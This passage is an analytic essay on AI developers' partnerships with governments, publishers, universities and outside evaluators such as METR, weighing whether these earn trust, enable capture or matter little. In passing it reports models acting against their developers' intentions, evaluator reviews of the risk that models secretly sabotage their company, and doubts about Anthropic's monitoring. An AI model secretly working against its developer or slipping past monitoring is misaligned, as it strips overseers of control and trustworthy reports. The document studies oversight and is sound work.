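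Testing agreements make a better case than licences because they let outsiders see what a company normally keeps private. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how voluntary consultations with American and British government testers grew into a lasting arrangement that let them examine Anthropic's systems at several stages of development. The testers also received internal security information and versions of the models that the public never saw, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. They tried to get round early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found. Without the partnership, the testers would have had to wait for the public release.

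The British AI Security Institute says it works with developers so that governments can learn more about the risks of AI and developers can get help making their systems more secure. Some of that help would be hard to find elsewhere. For example, Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, on a classifier, a program that flags possible misuse in conversations. The agency can't see what people ask Claude, but it knows better than Anthropic which questions about nuclear technology are dangerous. Early data suggested that the classifier worked well on real conversations. Anthropic said it would share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build something similar.

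In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation extended its testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its director, Chris Fall, said that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding the most advanced models and described the agreements as work in the public interest, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Supporters can fairly say that the arrangement has spread from two developers to five without a law.

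Publishers and universities also gain money from the partnerships, along with a say in the product that they wouldn't otherwise have. When News Corp agreed to share its journalistic expertise with OpenAI, Sam Altman spoke of a future in which AI "deeply respects, enhances, and upholds" the standards of good journalism, according to OpenAI. Chatbots will answer questions about the news, and students will use them, whatever publishers and universities decide. An institution with a contract can at least ask for links to its articles or protection for its students' data.

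Some scholars support parts of this case. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, are mostly worried about industry influence, but they call some industry participation in policy inevitable and desirable because regulators need to see inside the technology and understand it. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, object to describing governments and AI companies as opponents in a contest that only one side can win. They sort the relationship into four patterns, according to whether a government or a company is acting and whether its action strengthens or weakens the other. A company can strengthen a government by complying with its rules, calling for oversight, making public services more efficient or adding to economic growth, but also through surveillance and propaganda. They show that cooperation can strengthen both sides,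 but not that it benefits the public.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 proposal, goes further and opposes putting a central government regulator in charge of AI. It argues that the industry might capture such a body, even without corruption, and that schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies might press the regulator to protect them from competition with AI. A supporter of the earned-trust view could add that agreements with many separate institutions are harder for any single interest to take over.

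The best reply is that the developer decides how much scrutiny it gets. In September 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos 5.1 model out of British pre-release testing and said that British researchers would receive it later. eWeek observed that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix its safeguards before launch. Anthropic broke no promise, because its participation had always been voluntary. *Beyond Training* (2026) makes a similar point about voluntary arrangements in general, including the Frontier Model Forum and the commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023. It concludes that formalising what willing companies already do produces "a floor that binds only the signatories", and that nobody can verify the companies' claims without a trusted third party. The government institutes could be that third party, but only for the models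 they receive.

The institutes' remits can also shrink. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the government no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much vetting took place. A writer at the University of Technology Sydney, commenting on Thomson's praise for OpenAI, remarked that News Corp "clearly finds trust in Altman where others see brazen disregard" for intellectual property (UTS, 2024). *The New York Times* was suing OpenAI at the time, so if both publishers had vetted OpenAI carefully, they came to opposite conclusions about the same conduct. Price is the simpler explanation for their disagreement, and the Guardian's quarrel with Cohere was also about payment.

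Public statements can't settle which view is right, because companies prepare them carefully. Richter's doctoral thesis, *Negotiating the future of AI* (2026), describes two interviews about one company's image. A speechwriter gave polished, optimistic answers on the record. A week earlier, a colleague had said privately that critics inside and outside the industry joked about words such as "trustworthy" and "responsible", which they saw as euphemisms for products built to make money. Supporting the earned-trust view takes evidence that partners looked closely and sometimes refused, which press releases rarely contain.

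### The capture view

Researchers were accusing technology companies of seeking unearned respectability before ChatGPT existed. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, used the term "ethics-washing" for companies that adopt the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation without committing to ethical behaviour. In one set of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, the number issued each year rose from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018. Green sees value in ethics but is concerned about who defines it, since a company that writes its own principles can call itself ethical and change very little.

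Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now leads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, explained why universities might go along with this. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argued that the celebrated advances in AI over the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power controlled by a few companies, and much less from scientific breakthroughs. Academics who want to study such systems therefore depend on those companies. Whittaker compared their position with that of American scientists in the Cold War, when military money influenced what researchers studied and dissenters were punished. OpenAI's NextGenAI grants, which come partly as credits, fit her argument.

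Partnerships can give companies legitimacy without anyone lying. The sociologist Casilli, recommending Whittaker's article on an Italian mailing list, picked out the passage in which she accuses companies of "funding and elevating their weakest critics". These critics are often AI ethics groups that take the present shape of the industry for granted. They believe what they write, but companies help determine which critics the public hears by funding some of them.

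An interviewee similarly told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already share their views instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in January and February 2024, most of them at American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence, meaning that companies steer which problems officials discuss. Experts identified direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews and influence through academia in ten. They mentioned status in seven interviews and the press in seven.

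In academia, the interviewees mentioned grants to laboratories, places on advisory boards, endowed professorships and university partnerships. Wei and colleagues add that these can favour the industry's views even when researchers remain independent, because a professor with more money and time publishes more. Status affects officials directly, since politicians like to be seen with "the cool tech CEO", as one interviewee put it. Executives also tell them that only people who build AI really understand it. A university's name could strengthen that claim, though the interviewees did not discuss this. Companies also pay for sponsored content and host events with news organisations, and journalists may move in the same social circles as executives. But two interviewees noted that some outlets are very hostile to technology companies.

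Wei and colleagues count something as regulatory capture only if companies influence policy through an identifiable mechanism and the resulting policy harms the public interest. If companies influence professors or journalists, those people must in turn influence officials. Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy met this definition, and Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that it did. The interviewers showed the experts a list of mechanisms before asking which mattered. The interviews also took place before most of the agreements with publishers, universities and governments existed, so the counts show what informed people were worried about in early 2024.

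*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent work on capture. It lists 27 mechanisms compiled from academic literature and news reports, and draws partly on earlier studies of industries such as tobacco, where companies funded research to protect their products.

| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations |
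| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials moving into industry jobs, officials owning shares in companies they oversee |
| Market influence | 4 | Industry consortia writing standards, large firms recruiting small ones to oppose a rule |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring existing law, moving to places with weaker rules, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Sponsoring events, funding research and education, exaggerating what AI can do, ethics-washing |

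Partnerships fall mostly in the last category. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla argued in 2021 that technology companies fund academics for some of the same reasons that tobacco companies did, and Birhane and colleagues build on that comparison. The paper discusses companies that fund journalism but does not list licences for news articles as a separate mechanism.

Birhane and colleagues then used the list to code 100 news articles. Two researchers read each article separately, recorded the mechanisms they saw and copied out the supporting passages. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common were attempts to influence public discussion and attempts to get round the law. Forty-nine of the articles also contained an argument used to justify the companies' conduct. The most frequent argument was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals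 to the national interest.

Those numbers depend a good deal on how the researchers chose the articles. They drew 25 at random from articles their own group had collected while discussing regulatory capture. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the group's articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and moves between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. The group's articles averaged about three instances each and the Reuters articles a little over two, with none in 11 of the Reuters articles. For the Reuters set, the researchers also searched titles for words such as "antitrust" and "regulat", which would have brought in many stories about companies in legal trouble.

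The coders often disagreed at first. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which is normal for difficult material, but other researchers might well arrive at different totals. One dispute concerned a partnership between the French AI developer Mistral and the German defence start-up Helsing. A news report presented the partnership as an attempt to build closer ties with the German government, and one coder recorded it as economic coercion of the government. The team then decided that this mechanism covered only explicit threats and dropped the label, so the partnership did not count.

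Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, and that they can't connect the mechanisms to regulators' decisions. Their evidence therefore falls far short of supporting their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Some of the instances even suggest the opposite, because a company that breaks copyright or privacy law and has to defend itself does not control its regulators. Birhane and colleagues would answer that repeated violations get officials used to weak enforcement. One of Wei's interviewees made a similar point about Facebook, where advertisers could target housing adverts by race for years while the authorities failed to understand what was happening.

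Capture also worries people with opposing views on regulation. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared rules that are too weak, or no rules at all. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns lawmakers that hurrying to regulate AI could itself lead to capture, because officials who know they lack expertise ask for help from companies that have it, and those companies have their own interests. Both sides think the danger is officials' dependence on the industry, but they recommend opposite remedies.

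### The limited-effect view

A regulator deciding whether a developer broke the law looks at the statute and the evidence, and a court may overturn a poorly reasoned decision. The regulator has little use for the fact that a respected newspaper sells its articles to the developer. Supporters of the limited-effect view think most official decisions about AI are like this, and that when officials do favour a developer, they do so for reasons that would exist without any partnership.

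Many of those reasons come from economic and military competition. Singh and Reuel list ways governments strengthen AI companies, such as subsidies, protection from antitrust cases, priority access to chips and energy, and promotion as national champions. They connect the American CHIPS and Science Act and China's "Made in China 2025" plan to the rivalry between the two countries, and they trace this behaviour back to the space race and the development of nuclear technology. A government that believes its security depends on strong AI companies will help them whether or not a university has bought their chatbot. The same government may restrict them when its interests change, and Singh and Reuel's examples include export controls, antitrust cases and limits on data.

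The view has some theoretical support from the institutional school, which holds that legitimacy comes from the surrounding culture. If officials learn from their own country's institutions what a proper company looks like, another partnership is unlikely to change their minds. Richter studied how companies, journalists, academics and officials in Germany, the United States and China negotiate a shared picture of what AI will become, partly through 40 interviews in 2022 and 2023. Germany, within the EU, tried to regulate for privacy and equality, while the United States left more to the market and China treated AI as both a political and an economic tool. Interviewees in several countries repeated that "Europe regulates" and "America innovates". OpenAI has had news partners on both sides of the Atlantic since 2023, and this difference between Europe and the United States has persisted.

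Evidence from American rulemaking also gives the view some support. Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before issuing it, which gives companies an opportunity to swamp officials with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. They used a language model to extract the cited sources, then classified the sources and the commenters. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. They found little support for the idea that public comments alone let the industry control regulators through information.

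Agencies don't necessarily act on the comments they cite, either. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-funded groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will stand up in court while they keep control of the policy. If officials treat an industry's detailed submissions this way, the name of a partner university probably won't impress them much.

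The history of the US testing agreements also fits this view. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the official notice of the May 2026 expansion, states that the government had renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. There is no sign that the partnerships had influenced the administration's policy in return. The day before the announcement, news organisations reported that the Trump administration was considering closer oversight of AI, including government clearance of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House was considering these tougher rules for all developers even though OpenAI and Anthropic had been cooperating with the testers since 2024.

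Critics reply that companies influence what officials regard as the national interest. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed reported that AI companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States can win an "AI arms race" with China. Birhane and colleagues found the same appeal in the news articles they studied, along with cases of governments repeating the industry's arguments as their own. An official may sincerely favour a developer for the sake of national security and still have got the idea from the developer. A partnership could make such influence easier by giving executives regular access to officials or by making them look like disinterested experts.

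Voters' preferences don't explain official behaviour very well either. Birhane and colleagues cite a survey in which 72% of British respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI, yet the British government has delayed its AI bill. This is only modest evidence against the limited-effect view, because people can favour a policy without basing their vote on it, and the government may have put growth first.

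Public comments are also only one of the channels open to companies, and a well-connected company would probably rely on others. A company that cites few studies in a public comment may have made its case to officials in private. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. In another count, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered that year were with industry. Tran and colleagues acknowledge other research showing that businesses have more influence over final rules than other commenters do.

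A contract can also create a new political interest when an agency comes to depend on a developer's software. Birhane and colleagues describe governments as deeply dependent on the infrastructure of large technology companies, and they cite research on companies that became hard to replace by redesigning public services in partnership with agencies. In such cases the official is responding to a practical interest, as the limited-effect view predicts, but a partnership created that interest.

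### Where the views disagree

All three views can explain why a developer has many respected partners and friendly regulators. Supporters of the earned-trust view would say it passed its examinations, critics would say it bought its support, and supporters of the limited-effect view would say the government needed it anyway. The views differ more usefully on three questions about what happens after developers sign partnership agreements.

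| Question | Earned-trust view | Capture view | Limited-effect view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do partnerships raise public trust while partners stay independent? | Trust rises most where partners examine the developer, and they go on criticising it | Trust rises whatever the developer does, and partners criticise it less | Trust moves little, and partners behave much as before |
| Do regulators soften towards partnered firms? | Only where test results or conduct justify it | Yes, even when conduct is poor | No more than towards similar firms without partners |
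| Do courts soften towards partnered firms? | Only where a partnership provides relevant evidence | Yes, as judges come to treat partnerships as proof of good conduct | No, because judges apply the law to the facts |

Under the earned-trust and capture views, but not the limited-effect view, partnerships lead people to think better of a developer. The first two views differ on how the partners behave afterwards. A newspaper that licenses its articles to a developer should keep investigating it as hard as it investigates other developers if the earned-trust view is right, and should ease off if the capture view is right. Reporters may also ease off without any instruction from their editors, which would be difficult to detect. Criticism could also fall because the developer has improved its conduct and deserves less of it.

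The three views differ on how a government would treat a partner that did badly in a test or broke a rule. On the earned-trust view, the government would act against the developer, perhaps sooner than against one it had no partnership with, because it knows more about its partner. On the capture view, it would overlook the fault or keep quiet about it. On the limited-effect view, it might be lenient, but only as lenient as it would be with an equally important developer without partners. That comparison is hard to make because the biggest developers have both the most partners and the most economic weight. The US testing agreements allow a rough version of it. From August 2024 until May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements while Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did not, and all five mattered to the government. If officials treated the two groups alike during those 21 months, the agreements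 probably had little influence on them.

The earned-trust and limited-effect views make nearly the same predictions about courts, so rulings can only help distinguish the capture view from the other two. A licence may be relevant in a copyright case, for instance as evidence that a market for such licences exists, and a judge who considers it is doing what the law requires. Such evidence can hurt a developer as easily as help it. Evidence of legal endogeneity would be judges treating the partnership itself as a sign of responsible behaviour without asking what the partner had examined.

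## Whether partnerships raise public trust and leave the partners independent

A respected partner helps an AI developer's public image only while people believe it would still criticise the developer. A partnership might improve the public's opinion of the developer while the partner stays as critical as before, or it might make the partner less critical without changing what the public thinks.

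### Public trust

The German experiments described earlier measured something close to the first effect, but for public services. A test of AI partnerships could use the same method. One group would read an article about a developer without partners. Three others would read that a university had bought the developer's chatbot for its students, that a newspaper had licensed its articles to the developer, or that a government laboratory had tested its model. Half the readers in those three groups would also learn who had paid whom. Everyone would then rate the developer and make a choice that carries some risk, such as whether to let the chatbot read their email. If the laboratory's test raised ratings much more than the newspaper's licence did, that would support the earned-trust view. Equal rises would suggest that people respond to the partner's name without considering what the partner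 had checked, as the capture view predicts.

The experiment would have to be large. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the difference to be detected. If σ is about 1.5 points and δ is 0.19, the gain from expert approval in the German follow-up, each group needs nearly 1,000 readers, so four groups need about 4,000. Testing whether news of a payment changes the effect would take even more readers. The follow-up was much smaller, so it could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

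Opinion polls on trust in AI companies can't replace such an experiment, because other events affect trust at the same time. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI promised more outside review while dealing with what the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra called a "wave of misalignment incidents", in which models had acted against their developers' intentions. A change in trust after that month would not show whether the promises had worked. Surveys of students before and after their university bought accounts would be more useful, if researchers also surveyed students at a similar university that had not bought them.

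Some organisations that partnered with technology companies later decided that the companies had gained more. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon were among the founders of the Partnership on AI in 2016, and its members included the American Civil Liberties Union and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) quotes a complaint from within the partnership that no non-profit had any power in it, and that the association ended up "serving a legitimating function". The human rights organisation Access Now left because it did not find that the partnership had changed how the companies behaved. These opinions do not measure the effect on the public, but they do show that the non-profits gave their names without getting the influence they had expected.

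*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that people believe academic work because of practices such as peer review, open methods and organised scepticism, and because universities have some independence from outside interests. It calls this authority fragile, since it depends on other people's trust. It advises universities to stop competing with corporate laboratories in building AI and instead to judge research quality and act as a counterweight to private interests. A university that depends on one developer for its students' software or its researchers' computing power would find it awkward to act as that counterweight.

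### News coverage and disclosure

Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* reports on the New York Times's lawsuit and ends by disclosing that Axios has "a content licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI", mostly to expand its local coverage. The article gives both sides' arguments on fair use and predicts that a win for the Times could badly damage AI companies' business models, while a win for OpenAI would be a massive blow to publishers. Axios later corrected its account of how the Times viewed the earlier rulings OpenAI relied on. The mistake could have come from haste as easily as from sympathy for a partner, and a single article isn't enough to tell which.

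Axios also has conflicting interests in the case. As OpenAI's partner, it benefits if OpenAI prospers, but as a publisher it benefits if the Times wins, because developers would then have to pay more for articles, including Axios's own. The same is true of every outlet with a licence, so a licensed newspaper may have no reason to favour its partner on copyright. The temptation to go easy on a partner is probably stronger on subjects where the publisher has no claim of its own, such as the safety of the developer's models or how the developer treats its staff.

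Readers learn from the note that a conflict of interest exists, but not how much money is involved, and they see it only after reading the story. Abdalla and Abdalla are sceptical of disclosure for this reason. They write that people in public health treat disclosure as a sign of a problem. They favour what an ethicist they quote calls sequestration, which means ending or severely reducing the ties between researchers and companies. Newspapers have long practised a mild version by separating the advertising department from the newsroom. That separation is harder in AI partnerships. OpenAI's money supports Axios's local reporting, and the Guardian is introducing ChatGPT Enterprise across its business, so both partnerships reach the newsroom.

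News outlets that license content to AI developers have published things their partners might prefer to keep private. *The Wall Street Journal*, for instance, reported what OpenAI was paying the Journal's parent company when neither side had announced a price. *The Seattle Times* and *Newsday* sued OpenAI after it had helped pay for AI specialists at both papers, but lawsuits are weaker evidence of independent reporting because publishers and their lawyers, rather than reporters, decide whether to sue.

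The proper test would compare coverage by outlets with and without deals, using the signing dates to separate the periods before and after. Researchers could count each licensed outlet's critical stories about OpenAI as a share of its critical stories about all AI developers, and compare the change after signing with the change at papers that never signed. Using shares accounts for papers that were always hostile to the industry, and the comparison papers account for a year in which OpenAI had more scandals. *The New York Times* would be a poor comparison because it is suing OpenAI. Even a careful count would miss the stories that editors never commissioned, where self-censorship would mostly occur.

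### Company money in universities

There is more evidence on universities, although the best-known count of professors' ties to industry predates ChatGPT. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants and awards from 14 large technology companies, including OpenAI. They also noted whether the companies had paid for any part of the professors' graduate training or had ever employed them. The percentages below leave out professors whose sites gave too little information.

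| Professors | Had a grant or award from these companies | Had any financial tie, past or present |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Published on AI ethics or fairness since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The first figure is uncertain because Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish the funding of 118 professors. If none of them had received a grant, the share would be 29%, and if all of them had, it would be 73%. The 97% is based on only 33 people. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that both percentages are higher for people who write about AI ethics than for computer scientists as a whole. Because companies' general interest in AI might explain the difference, they also looked at everyone working on AI, and the share with grants was the same 58%. So the companies appear to have funded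 AI researchers generally, including ethicists, and the figures give little sign that they singled out their potential critics.

The count also includes awards of any size at any stage of a career, and in the wider measure an internship or a postdoctoral fellowship is enough. Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote later, so they measured exposure to company money, not its influence. The same limit applies to their search of *Nature* and *Science* for commentary on AI and fairness. They found 17 pieces by academics or industry researchers on AI's effects on society, ten of which had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to the companies.

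Conferences are a more direct route to influence, because organisers choose the speakers and the questions. Between 2015 and 2019, every ethics workshop but one at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had an organiser who worked or had recently worked for one of these companies. The other workshop had organisers from banks. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, took money from the companies in each of its first three years. Abdalla and Abdalla suspect that these ties steer discussion towards problems that engineers can solve, such as making a model's error rates equal between groups, and away from whether to build the model at all.

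Abdalla and Abdalla use the tobacco industry as a guide to what to look for. They take four purposes of industry funding from the literature on tobacco: to make the industry look socially responsible, to influence the universities it funds, to shape individual scientists' research questions, and to find sympathetic academics it can use. They offer a parallel from the technology industry for each. For the third, for example, they cite leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. The documents are evidence that Google interfered with its employees' research, but Abdalla and Abdalla can only suggest that grants to outside academics pass through similar checks.

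The tobacco comparison has weaknesses, several of which Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge. Lawsuits revealed what tobacco companies intended by forcing their internal papers into the open, but no lawsuit has done the same for technology grants. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore claim only that technology companies' money influences academics, not that the companies intend it to. They accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that harm from an algorithm is much harder to establish than a death from smoking. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly because it provokes a bad gut reaction, after academics who read early versions insisted that peer review would protect them. Health researchers had peer review too, which is a good answer to those academics, but readers should be more careful about accepting a comparison chosen partly for the reaction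 it causes.

Technology companies also differ from tobacco companies in the research they fund. Tobacco companies had reason to fund doubt about whether their product killed people. Most of the academic work that technology companies fund improves their products, and they have little to gain if its results are wrong. The comparison holds best for the small part of the funding that goes to research on harm. Google, at least, accepts that money can affect such research. When an advocacy group that received funding from Google's rival Oracle published work critical of Google, the company questioned the work because of who had paid for it.

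Ending company funding would not make academics independent, because many of them also need access to the companies' systems, and developers keep their models' training data and design secret. Abdalla and Abdalla say that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they treat as trade secrets, and they want laws that force companies to give unaffiliated academics access. Chesterman and Loy describe a growing dependence of the kind Whittaker warned about, and point to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which went partly to work done inside Google DeepMind.

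### Who decides what evaluators publish

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg told the US Congress that independent academics would study the abuse of social media in elections, and that Facebook would not control what they published. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly said that outside evaluators of AI developers' models and safety practices should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence" a few days later.

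Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources, who knew about the private talks, said the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

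Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports and usually removed only secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Reuters also saw one contract that, by Stan's account, let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, so terms evidently vary a good deal. Anthropic's answer confirms that it can hold back reports from new evaluators, whose independence the public has had the least chance to judge.

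*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, which works inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and it would test models and safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying Faculty directly. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said in the announcement that pooled or government money would be better but that neither existed yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

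Four weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the requirements for an evaluator, which rules out owning shares in the company being evaluated or depending on it financially or operationally. Faculty does not appear to meet that standard. Accenture as a whole is big enough to lose Anthropic's fees without much trouble, but Faculty may not be, and Accenture's staff rely on Anthropic's product every day. Anthropic was at least open about the funding problem, but it still has an evaluator with a famous corporate name that gets part of its income from Anthropic.

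### Four contracts with METR

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has examined Anthropic repeatedly on different terms, so its work shows more clearly how contract terms affect what the public learns.

| Date | What METR could examine | What Anthropic controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted risk report, internal documents, interviews with staff | Some of its answers stayed private | METR agreed that risk was low |
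| May 2026, with Google, Meta and OpenAI | Internal models and non-public evidence | Which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but not the wording | One public report and a private one for each company |
| 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto and redaction | Severe criticism, no redactions |
| 5 November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Redaction of non-public information | Conclusions published, most of the best evidence removed |

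METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the risk that Anthropic's models would secretly work against the company. METR agreed that the risk was low and judged Anthropic's redactions reasonable. An earlier draft of the review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version raised 3 and 9. METR explained that Anthropic had addressed many of the issues by revising its own report, and that some issues in the published version were new. Supporters of the earned-trust view can correctly say that the scrutiny improved Anthropic's report, and critics that Anthropic got to correct its mistakes before the public saw them. Readers can weigh both points because METR published the counts from both versions.

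A year later METR was much less satisfied. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. After reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

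Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes to the wording and method during Anthropic's check, but changed none of its conclusions. On the capture view, we would not expect an evaluator that depended on its partner's permission to review that partner so harshly. But the case can't show that veto rights are harmless. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from a document that Anthropic wrote, so the review contained few secrets worth cutting. Readers also never see vetoed reviews, so they can't tell how often developers veto them.

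In November METR published a much deeper study on better terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so outsiders have to trust METR's interpretation.

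The review with the fewest cuts therefore came from the contract that gave Anthropic the most control, while the study with the heaviest cuts came from a contract with better publication rights. The main reason is probably that evaluators with more access have more secrets to leave out. Reuters reported that what developers consider crucial secrets can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

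Even so, METR's deeper access revealed something that outsiders without it could not have found. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true speedup could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own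 early warning threshold. This is the best evidence so far for the earned-trust view, since METR used its access to correct the impression its partner had given the public.

### Terms that protect an evaluator

The right to publish is the most obvious protection. An evaluator needs to be able to publish its conclusions without the company's approval, and the company's power to cut must be limited to defined kinds of information. METR's right to disclose the cuts matters almost as much, because without it a reader might assume that the published evidence was complete. When six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR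 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Both reports are accurate, but most people will hear only that the company has no veto.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so an evaluator cannot just check a company against a standard. She thinks standards will develop only if evaluators publish their evidence and others can criticise it. If she is right, a trustworthy evaluator that publishes its verdict without its reasons helps the developer's reputation more than it helps the science.

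The second protection is how the evaluator is funded. METR is funded by donations and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Its tie to developers is much weaker than that of Faculty, which the developer pays for its work. Pooled funding would weaken the tie further, because no single company could punish an evaluator by withdrawing its share. Until a pool exists, a contract could fix the fee in advance and make it payable whatever the evaluator finds.

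Personal ties can affect a partner's independence even where no money changes hands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison is fair up to a point, but few people understand these models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do will know one another. METR published its harsh review a month after SE Gyges's piece, which suggests that the ties do not prevent criticism, though they may soften it.

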